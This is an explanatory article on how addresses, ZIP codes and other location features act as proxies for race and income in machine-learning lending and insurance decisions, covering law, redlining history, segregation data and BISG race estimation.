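# Geographic location as a proxy for race, income and other protected attributes in machine-learning decisions

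## What does it mean for location to stand in for race or income?

Banks, insurers, employers and public agencies use machine-learning models, which are programs that learn from past cases to predict outcomes in new ones, such as whether a borrower will repay or a driver will crash. Many of these models use information about where a person lives. People of different races and incomes tend to live in different places, so a model that uses addresses can end up sorting people by race or income, at least roughly, even when its data includes neither. An input that stands in for an attribute missing from the data is called a *proxy*.

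Suppose two people with the same salary, debts and repayment history apply to the same bank for a home loan. One lives in a mostly white ZIP code (the US postal code) and the other in a mostly Black one. The bank scores both with a race-blind model, meaning one that does not receive race as an input. The model approves the first applicant and rejects the second. Since only their ZIP codes differed, the ZIP code caused the different decisions, but it doesn't follow that race did.

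*Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) uses a hypothetical bank to show when location stands in for race. The bank serves four ZIP codes, two predominantly white and two predominantly Black. If it lends only in the two white ones, it is using ZIP code in place of race. If it instead lends only in the two suburban ZIP codes, one white and one Black, the rule has nothing to do with race, even though the bank could still infer race from an address and some applicants still lose a loan because of where they live. An applicant refused because of their address could have faced either rule. The bank could also select the white ZIP codes but deliberately hide the pattern by making offers to people who have shown little interest in borrowing and would probably decline. Its offers would then show no association with race, although the rule would still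 depend on telling white addresses from Black ones.

### Capacity, use and harm

A *protected attribute* is a characteristic, such as race or national origin, on which the law forbids a lender, employer or landlord to base certain decisions. The list varies by country and field. *Position* (Saxena, Horn and colleagues, 2024), a survey of fairness problems with location data, points out that US federal law protects marital status in credit but not in employment, while California protects it in employment too.

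Calling location a "proxy" for race can describe either a correlation or how a model works. In *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, Tschantz (2022) illustrates the first meaning with "Zip code is a proxy for race in lending" and the second with "The credit scoring model uses zip code as a proxy for race".

*Proxy capacity* is the correlation between an input and a protected attribute, or how well someone could recover the attribute from the input. It can vary widely across the values of a single input. Imagine a region of a hundred equally populous ZIP codes, ninety-nine of them 10 percent Black and one 90 percent Black. The region as a whole is about 11 percent Black, so for nearly everyone the ZIP code adds almost nothing to a guess about race. In the hundredth, a guess that a resident is Black would be right 90 percent of the time. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma 2026), written from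 the lender Upstart, measures capacity at an input's most revealing value or range of values rather than on average, because a flexible model can single out that value and treat the people who have it differently.

*Proxy use* means that the model's output depends on the input because of what the input reveals about the protected attribute. A home insurer that charges more in a low-lying ZIP code because houses there flood is not using location as a proxy for race in this sense, even if location predicts race in that city, because the premium would be the same whoever lived there. Researchers use the term loosely. Tschantz counts any influence of the input on the output as proxy use and calls the stricter idea "capacity induced proxy use". *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) also starts from the looser sense. The stricter sense is harder to prove, but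 it is closer to what people mean when they accuse a lender of using ZIP codes as a stand-in for race.

Whether using a proxy leaves anyone worse off is a separate question. Tschantz points out that a model can rely on a proxy and also produce a racial gap, but the gap may come from some other part of the model. So a map showing that ZIP code predicts race is not evidence that a particular model uses that relationship, and a gap in approval rates is not by itself evidence that ZIP code caused it.

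US law divides the problem differently. *Disparate treatment* means treating people differently because of a protected attribute, including through a deliberately chosen proxy. For example, a bank might exclude majority-Black ZIP codes from its lending area in order to avoid Black borrowers. *Disparate impact* means that a neutral rule disproportionately harms a protected group and lacks adequate justification. A minimum loan size could be an example, because it shuts out buyers wherever houses are cheap, and houses in majority-Black neighbourhoods sell for less than similar houses in majority-white ones.

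A race-blind model that comes to rely on ZIP code without anyone intending it is hard to classify legally. According to Weerts and colleagues, most scholars have assumed that leaving race out is enough to avoid disparate treatment in the United States, because US law requires intent or an explicit racial classification. Sharma reports the argument that a model trained on ZIP codes can still amount to disparate treatment. European Union law similarly distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination, but direct discrimination does not require intent, so Weerts and colleagues think it could cover some algorithms that the US rule would miss.

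### The forms location takes in a model

ZIP codes get most of the attention, but a location feature, meaning any input derived from place, can take many forms:

- A ZIP code, which the postal service draws up for delivering mail.
- A census tract, a US statistical area of roughly 4,000 people, usually smaller than a ZIP code area.
- The coordinates of a home, a shop or a reported crime.
- A rating territory, which an insurer marks out for setting prices.
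- A distance, for example from an applicant's home to a job or a relative. It can be a straight line, a length of road or a travel time, and these can differ a good deal. Saxena and colleagues note that two houses equally far from a hospital by road may be very unequal in practice where traffic is heavy or public transport is missing.
- A neighbourhood average, such as the median income or the crime rate of the surrounding area. The model never receives the name of the place, but everybody who lives there gets the same number.
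- A trace that a device leaves behind. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, describes Street Bump, an app that used the GPS in Boston drivers' phones to report bad roads. If poorer residents own fewer smartphones, the city hears less about the potholes in their streets.

Many other inputs, such as surnames and occupations, correlate with race. Saxena and colleagues argue that location is unusual because it often correlates with several protected attributes at once and because people tend to treat it as a neutral technical fact. Location also has no natural unit, so analysts who group the same households by different boundaries or at a different scale can find different patterns. A location feature may therefore look like a strong proxy at one level of detail and a weak one at another.

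### Where income stands in the law

Income is not a protected attribute under US federal law. A lender may ask about an applicant's income and refuse a loan because it is too low. Using ZIP code to estimate income does not by itself violate federal discrimination law.

Some US laws come close to protecting income. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate because some or all of an applicant's income comes from public assistance, which protects the source of the income but not its amount. Several states have similar "source of income" protections in housing, which can stop a landlord from rejecting tenants who would pay with a government housing voucher. Saxena and colleagues counted 15 such states as of 2020. Some other countries go further. South Africa's constitution prohibits unfair discrimination based on social origin, and French law prohibits discrimination based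 on vulnerability arising from a person's economic situation.

Income still matters to racial discrimination because income and race overlap. Zuiderveen Borgesius gives the example of an employer that trains a model to find good workers and defines a good worker as one who is rarely late. In the example, poorer employees live further from the city centre and lose more time to traffic jams and unreliable trains. If people with an immigrant background are poorer on average, they tend to get lower scores too, however well they do the job. Where income does not overlap with a protected attribute, most discrimination statutes do not apply, since they cover only the attributes they list. A system could sort people by wealth and increase inequality without discriminating on any listed attribute.

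### Why race goes with place in the United States

An American address can predict race largely because law, private contracts and federal policy kept Black households out of most neighbourhoods for much of the twentieth century. *New Evidence on Redlining by Federal Housing Programs in the 1930s* (Fishback, Rose and colleagues, 2021) cites estimates that racial segregation grew in each decade from 1900 to 1930, in both the North and the South. White owners and developers wrote deed covenants that barred Black occupants. These covenants covered most of Baltimore outside the Black districts until 1948, when the Supreme Court ruled that courts could not enforce them.

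The federal government entered the mortgage market during the Depression through two agencies. The Home Owners' Loan Corporation (HOLC), founded in 1933, bought troubled mortgages and refinanced them on easier terms. The Federal Housing Administration (FHA), founded a year later, insured new loans by private lenders, who in return had to offer lower interest rates and longer terms. Both agencies rated neighbourhoods and treated Black residents as a risk.

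The US Federal Housing Administration (FHA) explicitly considered race when it assessed a location. *Pair HOLC Maps with FHA Maps to Tell a More Complete Story* (Brown, 2023) uses archival records to show that the agency's 1936 manual told valuers to check the surrounding area for "incompatible racial and social groups" and to predict whether these groups would move in. The agency also made maps with eight statistics printed on nearly every residential block, including the percentage of residents "of a race other than white". A lender who consulted one of these maps did not need to know an individual applicant's race.

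The agency's rationale was financial. Congress had told it to insure only "economically sound" loans, and its staff believed that house prices fell when a neighbourhood's racial make-up changed. Fishback and colleagues accept that this was true at the time, and add that the FHA's refusals probably strengthened the pattern. The forecast therefore seems to have been accurate because of discrimination. It also didn't require the FHA to refuse these loans. Savings and loan associations, whose leaders shared the same prejudices, kept lending in the neighbourhoods the FHA avoided and adjusted down payments and loan lengths to the risk.

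Fishback and colleagues searched county land records in three cities. In Greensboro, North Carolina, which had about 1,300 Black homeowners by 1940, they found only one FHA-insured loan to a Black borrower. They found none in Peoria, Illinois, and 25 in Baltimore. Eleven of the Baltimore loans were in Morgan Park, a prosperous development that met the FHA's demand for racial stability because its covenants admitted only Black residents. A much larger study, published in *Nature* in July 2026, matched mortgage records from 38 states to the census. Hamm (2026) reports in *Exclusionary federal mortgage lending widened racial wealth gap in the US* that the study found Black people, a tenth of the population, received 2 percent of FHA loans between 1935 and 1947 and 5 percent of loans under the Veterans Administration's programme. Foreign-born borrowers received loans from both programmes roughly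 in proportion to their share of the population.

### The dispute over the HOLC maps

The HOLC is better known today than the FHA because its maps survived. Between 1935 and 1940 it graded the neighbourhoods of 239 cities from A (green) to D (red), and gave nearly every Black neighbourhood a D. *Redlining* means refusing or restricting credit, insurance or services in a neighbourhood because of who lives there. Planetizen traces the word to community activists in Chicago in the late 1960s and says that the connection with the HOLC came later, although many people suppose that the word comes from these maps.

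Many scholars since the 1980s have held that the HOLC's maps steered lenders away from Black neighbourhoods and so caused much of the decline that followed, but Amy Hillier, who worked through the archives for her dissertation, concluded in 2001 that they had not. She writes in Penn LDI's *One Agency's Maps Are Known for Documenting Redlining* that redlining was real, but that the HOLC did not share its maps widely with the private lenders who financed most homes, and that others were making similar maps anyway. Loan records support her conclusion for the HOLC and the FHA. The HOLC had made 90 percent of its loans before the mapping began, and in Baltimore, Black owners were 4 percent of homeowners but about 10 percent of HOLC borrowers. The FHA avoided the same neighbourhoods before and after the maps were made.

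The redlining maps locked in existing segregation and did not create it, according to research by Fishback, LaVoice, Shertzer and Walsh summarised in NBER's *Searching for the Origins of Redlining of Black Neighborhoods* (2021). *HOLC Maps*, a statistical study of how the appraisers assigned grades, attributes at most 4 to 20 percent of the concentration of Black households in the lowest-rated zones to racial bias in the drawing of the maps. Most of those households already lived in districts that would have scored badly on other grounds.

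The best evidence that the maps themselves changed neighbourhoods comes from Aaronson, Hartley and Mazumder, in *The Effects of the 1930s HOLC "Redlining" Maps*. They compared blocks on either side of HOLC boundaries in 149 cities, using as controls other boundaries where the two sides had differed in similar ways beforehand. The lower-graded side went on to have less homeownership, lower house values and, along the D–C lines, a growing Black share of residents. By their estimate, the maps account for 15 to 30 percent of the gap between D and C neighbourhoods in homeownership and Black population share from 1950 to 1980, and for 40 percent of the gap in house values. These differences could also have arisen if the appraisers were good at predicting which streets would decline. Aaronson and colleagues therefore also compared cities just above and just below 40,000 people, the minimum population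 for HOLC mapping. The cities just above the cutoff later did worse, which appraisers' predictions about individual streets cannot explain.

A mechanism is missing, because maps can change lending only if lenders see or copy them. Brown quotes a 1936 article in which the HOLC's parent body, the Federal Home Loan Bank Board, boasted that "several hundred institutions" had begun to keep their own security maps with its help. Reaves, Newton and colleagues (2026), in *How the Federal Home Loan Bank Board Shared Home Owners' Loan Corporation Maps*, argue that private lenders took up race-based mapping because of the HOLC's work. Fishback and colleagues answer that teaching lenders to make maps is different from giving them the HOLC's. That's a fair point about the HOLC's own maps, but it weakens the broader charge less, because a bank could redline just as well with a map it made itself. Aaronson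 and colleagues concede that probably nobody will ever know how much lenders used the originals.

The evidence that the FHA excluded Black borrowers is much stronger than the evidence that the HOLC maps had any effect. The three-city loan records stop in 1940 and cover only the federal programmes, so they can't rule out a later influence on private lenders, who would have to account for most of the maps' effect. The population cutoff is good evidence that the mapping programme had an effect, but only for small cities. All the researchers in this debate accept that segregation came before the maps and that federal policy then reinforced it.

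The Fair Housing Act of 1968 outlawed racial discrimination in selling, renting and financing homes, and Congress added the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974 and the Community Reinvestment Act in 1977. Aaronson and colleagues found that many of the differences they measured at the HOLC boundaries shrink after about 1970, and they suggest that these laws may have helped. But the laws did not relocate anyone, or give families the homes they had been unable to buy in 1940 or the wealth those homes would have brought their children. Neighbourhoods that the HOLC coloured red are still, on average, poorer and less white than those it coloured green.

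## How much does an address reveal about a person's race and income?

An address reveals a lot about a person's race in some American cities and only a little in others. It reveals less about income, because most neighbourhoods contain households with very different incomes. Adding a surname makes the guess about race much more accurate, though it is still wrong more often for some people than for others.

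### Segregation in the 2020 census

Researchers usually measure segregation with the *dissimilarity index*, which compares how two groups spread across the census tracts of a metropolitan area. For Black and white residents the formula is

D = 100 × ½ × Σ |bᵢ/B − wᵢ/W|

where bᵢ and wᵢ are the numbers of Black and white residents in tract i, and B and W are the totals for the whole area. D is 0 if every tract has the same mix and 100 if no tract contains both groups. A value of 60 means that 60 percent of either group would have to change tracts to even things out.

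*Less Separate, No Less Unequal* (Logan, Stults and McKane, 2022) reports that the average segregation index between Black and white residents fell from 73 in 1980 to 55 in 2020. The 2020 average was 45 for Hispanic and white residents and 40 for Asian and white residents, and both have changed little in forty years. *Metropolitan Segregation* (Logan and Stults, 2021) reports Black–white figures of 77 for Newark, 75 for Milwaukee and 74 for Chicago, but an average of only 34 for metropolitan areas where less than 5 percent of residents are Black. The same location feature can therefore be a much stronger proxy for race in some cities than in others.

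According to *The changing spatial pattern of metropolitan racial segregation, 1900–2020*, total Black–white segregation across 219 metropolitan areas peaked around 1960 and is now below its 1930 level, but segregation between larger areas has increased. So a coarse location feature, such as the name of a suburb, may keep much of its power to predict race even where individual streets become more mixed.

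The dissimilarity index does not give the chance that a particular resident is Black. The *exposure index* comes closer. It averages the racial make-up of all tracts, weighting each tract by the number of people from one group who live there, and so describes the neighbourhood of that group's typical member. Logan and Stults give these averages for metropolitan areas in 2020:

| Typical resident | White neighbours | Black neighbours | Hispanic neighbours | Asian neighbours |
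|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 69% | 9% | 12% | 6% |
| Black | 34% | 41% | 17% | 6% |
| Hispanic | 34% | 12% | 45% | 8% |
| Asian | 44% | 10% | 19% | 25% |

Black people made up about 12 percent of US adults in the 2010 census. Someone who knew only that figure would give any adult a 12 percent chance of being Black. For the average Black resident of a metropolitan area, knowing the census tract raises that estimate to 41 percent, but a guess of "not Black" would still seem more likely to be correct. In the Detroit area, the average Black resident lives in a tract that is three-quarters Black, so the tract alone would usually be enough to guess correctly.

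### Incomes inside one neighbourhood

Most income inequality in the United States is between households in the same neighbourhood. RSA Blog's *Beyond the Gini coefficient to understand income inequality within and between regions* presents preliminary results for 2010 to 2018 using Theil's T, a measure that splits inequality exactly into parts within and between areas. Between 75 and 78 percent of national household income inequality was within census tracts, and about 15 percent was between tracts. The rest was between counties and states. A model given the average income of every tract would therefore still miss at least three-quarters of the inequality.

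ZIP codes are larger and can be even more mixed. In one extreme case, ZIP code 33316 in Fort Lauderdale, Florida, the richest fifth of households averaged $461,798 a year and the poorest fifth $13,279, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *America’s zip codes with the widest income gaps* (2021). Incomes vary within even the most equal ZIP codes. The Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 when all households have the same income to 1 when one household has all the income, was 0.482 nationally in 2019. 24/7 Wall St.'s *The Zip Code With the Smallest Income Gap in Every State* (2021) lists the most equal ZIP code in each state, with coefficients from 0.225 to 0.354, roughly half to three-quarters of the national figure.

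Several studies have tested how well a neighbourhood average stands in for a person's own income. Moss, Johnson and colleagues (2021), in *Comparisons of individual- and area-level socioeconomic status as proxies for individual-level measures*, linked about 2.8 million American adults to their census tracts and checked whether household and tract incomes fell on the same side of the national median. They fell on opposite sides for 38 percent of people, with 21 percent having low incomes but living in higher-income tracts and 17 percent the reverse. Using counties instead of tracts raised the error rate to 42 percent, compared with about 50 percent for random guessing. Splitting everyone at the median discards information about the extremes, so a model that used exact tract incomes would probably do somewhat better.

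*Evaluating the Use of Zip Codes as a Proxy for Socioeconomic Status*, a 2026 study of joint-replacement patients at one medical centre, found that the average home value in a ZIP code explained 21 percent of the variation in the value of patients' own homes. The averages were about 18 percent too high for these patients, whereas earlier research at another centre found them about 30 percent too low. A correction that works for one set of patients could therefore make the errors worse for another.

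The problem extends beyond the United States. *On the validity of area-based income measures to proxy household income*, a 2008 Canadian study, found that neighbourhood income put at least 85 percent of households in the wrong tenth of the income distribution. Random guessing would be wrong 90 percent of the time. The test is strict, since placing a household in the fourth tenth when it belongs in the third counts as an error. Even so, a lender or insurer that wanted to know a person's income would learn little from the neighbourhood figure.

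Neighbourhood income is also a worse guide to household income for some racial groups than for others. In Logan and colleagues' data for 2015 to 2019, Black households with incomes above about $100,000 lived in tracts where, on average, 12.3 percent of residents were poor. The average was 13.3 percent for white households with incomes below $45,000 and 7.6 percent for affluent white households. A model that used tract poverty to fill in missing incomes would therefore give similar estimates for a well-off Black household and a poor white one. So a location feature that a developer chose as a rough measure of income can also reflect race, even among people who earn the same amount.

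### Estimating race from a surname and an address

US lenders outside the mortgage market generally may not ask applicants about race, which leaves regulators without the information they need to look for discrimination. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency for consumer lending, got around this by estimating race. CFPB's *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014) explains the method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It starts with the racial make-up of everyone in the country who has a given surname and then updates those percentages with the person's place of residence:

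P(race | surname, place) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(place | race)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so to get probabilities the analyst computes the right-hand side for each of six racial and ethnic groups and divides each result by the sum of all six. P(place | race) is the share of a group's national population that lives in the place, not the racial make-up of the place, which would be P(race | place).

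The Bureau's example is a person called Smith who lives in California. The third column below is the product of the first two, and the last column is each product divided by the sum of the products, 8.06 percent.

| Group | Share of Smiths | Share of the group living in California | Product | Probability for a Smith in California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 73.35% | 7.91% | 5.80% | 72.00% |
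| Black | 22.22% | 6.03% | 1.34% | 16.61% |
| Hispanic | 1.56% | 27.76% | 0.43% | 5.37% |
| Multiracial | 1.63% | 17.52% | 0.29% | 3.54% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 0.40% | 33.35% | 0.13% | 1.65% |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 0.85% | 7.86% | 0.07% | 0.83% |

A relatively small share of Black Americans live in California, so learning that Smith lives there lowers the probability that Smith is Black from 22 to 17 percent. A state is too large to change the estimate much. If Smith instead lives in a tract with 2,000 Black adults, 1,000 white adults and nobody else, the same calculation with the Bureau's national population figures gives a 78 percent probability that Smith is Black. The tract alone would give 67 percent. The surname raises the estimate because Smith is a more common name among Black Americans than among white Americans, even though most Smiths are white.

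The formula is exact only if surname and place are independent within each racial group. Among Asian people, for example, surname must be unrelated to where someone lives. Greengard and Gelman (2024), in *An improved BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation*, give a counterexample: Korean surnames are common in Fort Lee, New Jersey, while Asian surnames across the river in Manhattan are much more likely to be Chinese. To measure the error from this assumption alone, they gave BISG exact counts for Florida's registered voters, which ruled out errors from outdated or mismatched census data. BISG still underestimated the number of Hispanic voters in 88 percent of counties, and in nearly half of all counties it was off by at least 25 percent.

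A newer test suggests that the assumption is usually close to true. Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai (2026), in *lBISG*, converted surnames into lists of numbers that capture similarities in spelling and origin. Among people of the same race in Florida and North Carolina, differences between counties explained at most 0.61 percent of the variation in these numbers beyond what chance would produce. Both findings can be right, because a small departure from the assumption across a whole state can still cause a large percentage error in counties with few Hispanic voters, where Greengard and Gelman found consistent undercounts.

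### How accurate the estimates are

The Bureau tested BISG on 190,435 mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, because mortgage lenders record applicants' race. It compared BISG with estimates from surname alone and from place alone, using the area under the curve, or AUC. For Black applicants, the AUC is the chance that the method gives a randomly chosen Black applicant a higher probability of being Black than a randomly chosen applicant of another race. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect method would score 1.

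| Applicants | Place alone | Surname alone | Both (BISG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Hispanic | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| White | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.94 |

Black applicants are the only group that location identifies better than surname does. Black and white Americans share many surnames, whereas many Hispanic and Asian surnames are distinctive enough that an address adds little once the name is known. A model that receives addresses but no names will therefore tend to identify Black applicants more easily than Hispanic or Asian ones. When the Bureau could match an exact address, it based its place-only estimates on the census block group, a small subdivision of a tract, so a model with only ZIP codes would probably do worse.

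The AUC makes BISG look better at labelling individuals than it is, because only 6 percent of the applicants were Black and the score measures whether BISG ranks them above other applicants, not whether it gives them high probabilities of being Black. BISG gave 5,210 applicants a probability of at least 80 percent. Of these, 89 percent had reported that they were Black, but this group included only 39 percent of all the Black applicants in the sample. BISG gave 12 percent of Black applicants a probability below 10 percent.

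Smaller areas should in principle reveal more. For example, if a ZIP code consists of two equally populous blocks, one entirely Black and one entirely white, knowing a resident's ZIP code gives only even odds on their race, but knowing their block identifies it. In *Minmaxing of Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding and Geography Level Ups*, Clark, Curiel and Steelman (2022) noted that much existing work relies on surnames alone or with counties, and tested the effect of geographic level on Georgia's voter file. For white and Black voters, ZIP codes were an acceptable substitute for exact addresses. For Asian and Hispanic voters, census blocks gave the most accurate estimates.

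Georgia's result suggests that Black–white segregation there occurs between areas large enough for ZIP codes to capture much of it, which fits the national rise in segregation between larger areas. But Clark and colleagues also used surnames, which can make up for some of the lost geographic detail. A model without names might lose more accuracy from the switch to ZIP codes.

### Who gets misclassified

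A neighbourhood average can be accurate and still be a poor description of residents who differ from their neighbours. Suppose a census tract is 70 percent white and 30 percent Black, and an analyst knows nothing else about its residents. The analyst's best guess for each resident is white, which is right for 70 percent of them but wrong for every Black resident.

A surname softens this problem without removing it. Argyle and Barber (2022), in *Misclassification and Bias in Predictions of Individual Ethnicity from Administrative Records*, applied BISG to Florida's 2018 voter file and assigned each voter to the most probable group. With surname and tract, it got 16 percent of all voters wrong. The errors fell very unevenly:

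- 6.5 percent of white voters
- 14.6 percent of Hispanic voters
- 43.5 percent of Black voters
- 47.5 percent of Asian voters

BISG was least accurate for people who belonged to a small minority in their tract. Where a voter's race made up less than 20 percent of the tract, the error rate was often above 65 percent, especially for Black and white voters. Error rates were lower for Hispanic voters in these tracts, presumably because their surnames also helped identify their ethnicity.

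Income matters because it shapes who lives near whom. Black voters in tracts with the highest incomes, the most college graduates or the most homeowners were extremely likely to be misclassified as non-Black. White voters were misclassified more often in poorer tracts. These patterns partly cancel out, so the overall error rate changes much less with tract income. Someone who checked only the overall rate could conclude that neighbourhood income made little difference. Adding the voters' party registration, sex and age did not change the pattern much.

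A lender that used census tract as a stand-in for race would tend to treat a Black professional in a wealthy white suburb as white, and a white tenant in a poor Black district as Black. So even deliberate discrimination by address would miss some of its targets and harm some other people. These errors also distort audits that rely on estimated race.

Some of the error comes from assigning each person to one group. Chasalow and colleagues estimated the racial make-up of Florida's voters by giving each person the most likely label, which made the white share 5.8 percentage points too high and the Black share 2.2 points too low. When they averaged the probabilities instead, the white share was 1.4 points too low and the Black share 0.8 points too low. Averaging works well for estimating the size of each group, but it doesn't identify which residents are Black.

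### Richer signals than a ZIP code

Machine learning can infer race from a name and address more accurately than BISG does. Chalavadi, Leitch and Pastor (2025), in *STRATA*, replaced BISG's fixed formula with a neural network that reads a name letter by letter and learns how names and neighbourhood characteristics combine. They trained it mainly on voter files from Florida, Georgia and North Carolina. On 981,288 voters held out of the training data, it labelled 17.8 percent of non-white voters as white, compared with 28.0 percent for BISG. The improvement is substantial, but the test voters came from the same three states as most of the training data. The model also used names, so a lender's model with only an address could not match it.

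The name-and-place approach can also work outside the United States. BISG needs a table of how often each surname occurs in each group, which few other countries publish. Chasalow and colleagues replaced the table with lists of typical names generated by language models and tested the result on Lebanon's 2018 voter registry, which records each voter's religious sect. For Armenian Orthodox voters, the smallest sect, the method had an average precision of 0.69. Average precision measures how well the method ranks members of a sect ahead of everyone else, and a perfect score is 1. In countries where religion varies by place, an address may therefore help reveal a person's sect much as it helps reveal race in the United States.

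Satellite images and place embeddings describe a place in more detail than a ZIP code or a census average. A satellite image shows roofs, gardens and road surfaces. A place embedding is a list of numbers that a model learns to summarise an area, for example from its shops, buildings and traffic. Both can help a model match an unfamiliar neighbourhood to a similar one in its training data, and they can fill in where census figures are old or missing. But households in the same building share the same image and embedding, so these inputs cannot distinguish a Black tenant from a white tenant there, however detailed they become.

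A mobility trace, the record of where a phone has been, can distinguish those two tenants. The place where the phone spends most nights is usually the owner's home, so a full trace reveals at least as much about race and income as the address does. It can also include a workplace, a school, a clinic or a church. If the two tenants worship in different congregations or work in different parts of the city, their traces will differ even though their addresses match.

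## How does a model that never sees race come to use location in its place?

A race-blind model can score neighbourhoods differently without anyone intending it. Training adjusts a model's predictions to fit the outcomes of past cases, so if those outcomes vary by place, the predictions will too. Outcomes can vary because the place itself affects them, or because the people who made past decisions or kept the records treated some areas worse. They can also vary because residents of different places differ in an attribute, such as race, that predicts the outcome but is missing from the model's data.

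These explanations are easy to confuse because they can all produce exactly the same model. Imagine two neighbourhoods of equal size, Northside and Southside. Group A makes up 20 percent of Northside and 80 percent of Southside, and everyone else belongs to group B. A lender trains a model on its past loans with the neighbourhood as the only input, and the model predicts that 6 percent of borrowers in Northside and 9 percent in Southside will default. Any of these three histories could lie behind those predictions:

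| Why the records differ | Actual default rate in Northside | Actual default rate in Southside | Actual gap between A and B | Predicted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place affects default | 6% for everyone | 9% for everyone | 1.8 points | 1.8 points |
| Records overstate defaults in Southside | 6% for everyone | 6% for everyone | None | 1.8 points |
| A and B default at different rates | 10% for A, 5% for B | 10% for A, 5% for B | 5 points | 1.8 points |

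The average prediction is 8.4 percent for members of A and 6.6 percent for members of B, whichever history is true. The 1.8-point gap is correct under one history, spurious under another and too small under the third. Nobody could tell which history is true by inspecting the model. Adding race to the data would show whether A and B default at different rates within a neighbourhood, but finding the faulty records would require an independent check of who actually defaulted.

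### When the place itself matters

A car parked on a crowded street is more likely to get hit, whoever owns it. A lender that has to sell a house after a default recovers less where house prices have fallen. When location is predictive for reasons like these, a model that uses it is not using it as a proxy for race in the strict sense, because location would be just as useful if the model also had data on everyone's race.

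The resulting racial gap can still be large. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical lender that approves everyone in a high-income neighbourhood and nobody in a low-income one of the same size. An advantaged group makes up 70 percent of the first neighbourhood and 30 percent of the second, so the lender approves 70 percent of that group and 30 percent of the other, even though neighbours always get the same decision. A model trained to copy these decisions from addresses alone would reproduce the 40-point gap.

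A real effect of place may itself have a discriminatory history. House prices in a formerly redlined neighbourhood may be low partly because lenders once refused to lend there, but they still affect what a lender can recover today. *Equal Protection Under Algorithms* (2020), a law review article on the tools that US courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend or miss a hearing, considers a rule that would exclude any input whose correlation with race comes from past discrimination. The article points out that nearly all of these tools would break this rule, because they use criminal history, which partly reflects discriminatory policing.

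Barocas (2019) observes in *How Machines Learn to Discriminate* that accurate decisions often require inputs that correlate with protected attributes, and that there is no obvious point at which the correlation becomes too strong or the input relevant enough to justify it. This makes it hard to base a rule on the strength of the correlation.

### When past decisions were biased by area

A model trained on human decisions learns to predict what those people would have done. Zuiderveen Borgesius gives the example of a British medical school that, in the 1980s, built a program to sort applications based on its earlier admissions. The program discriminated against women and people with an immigrant background because the earlier selectors had done so.

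If loan officers used to turn down creditworthy applicants from Southside, the training data would contain many refusals that the applicants' finances could not explain. A model with access to addresses would fit those refusals by lowering Southside's scores. It could not distinguish refusals based on bad credit from those based on a loan officer's opinion of the neighbourhood. Similarly, police who concentrate on certain neighbourhoods will record more of the crime there, and a model trained on their records may send them back to the same places.

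More data doesn't solve this problem, because additional biased decisions only give the model a more precise estimate of the bias. Testing the model on decisions held back from training doesn't expose the problem either. The same people made those decisions, so a model that reproduces their bias scores better than one that doesn't.

A lender can avoid copying its loan officers' decisions by predicting repayment instead of approval. But it observes repayment only for the applicants it approved, so it may have little data on the neighbourhoods it used to avoid.

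### When location fills in for a missing attribute

Suppose that the last row of the table is true. Members of A default at a rate of 10 percent and members of B at 5 percent, wherever they live. The model's predictions are then weighted averages of those two rates:

Northside: 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 5% = 6%

Southside: 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 5% = 9%

Two members of B with the same 5 percent risk get different scores because one has more neighbours from A. The one in Southside gets a prediction of 9 percent, nearly double the true figure. A member of A in Northside benefits from the opposite error, with a prediction of 6 percent instead of 10. Yet 9 percent of Southside's borrowers do default, so a lender that checked the model's accuracy by neighbourhood would find nothing wrong.

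If the lender gave the model everyone's group, the model would predict 10 percent for A and 5 percent for B, and knowing the neighbourhood would no longer improve the prediction. The model uses location only because the group is missing from its data. Tschantz calls this relationship "substituting", and it is the clearest case of a model using location in place of race.

The effect of the 1.8-point gap depends on how the lender uses the scores. If the lender refuses everyone with a predicted default rate above 7.5 percent, it will refuse all of Southside and none of Northside. It will therefore refuse 80 percent of A and 20 percent of B, a gap of 60 points. With a cutoff of 10 percent, it would refuse nobody, so approval rates would be the same for both groups.

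### How much of the gap location carries

In the example, location lets the model reproduce 1.8 points of the 5-point gap between the groups, or 36 percent. A general rule gives this share whenever the difference between the groups is the same in every location and location itself has no effect on the outcome.

Let A equal 1 for members of the group and 0 for everyone else. Write p for P(A | place), the group's share of the population in a given place, and π for its share overall. If members of B default at rate b and members of A at rate b + d, the best prediction for a place is

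b + d × p

The predicted gap is therefore d times the difference between the average p for members of A and the average p for members of B. Members of A are more likely to live where p is high, so each place counts in proportion to p in their average and in proportion to 1 − p in the average for B. Writing E for the average over the whole population, this gives

average p for A = E[p²] / π

average p for B = (π − E[p²]) / (1 − π)

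Subtracting the second from the first gives

(E[p²] − π²) / (π(1 − π)) = Var(p) / Var(A)

because E[p²] − π² is the variance of p, and π(1 − π) is the variance of a variable that equals 1 with probability π and 0 otherwise. So the share of the gap that location carries is

**Var(P(A | place)) / Var(A)**

In the example, p is 0.2 or 0.8 and averages 0.5, so its variance is 0.09. The variance of A is 0.25, and 0.09 divided by 0.25 is 0.36.

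Sociologists use the same ratio to measure segregation. It is 0 if every place has the same mix of groups, in which case location carries none of the gap, and 1 if the groups live entirely apart, in which case location carries all of it. The ratio is also the difference between two exposure figures. The typical member of A lives in a neighbourhood that is 68 percent A, and the typical member of B lives in one that is 32 percent A, a difference of 36 points.

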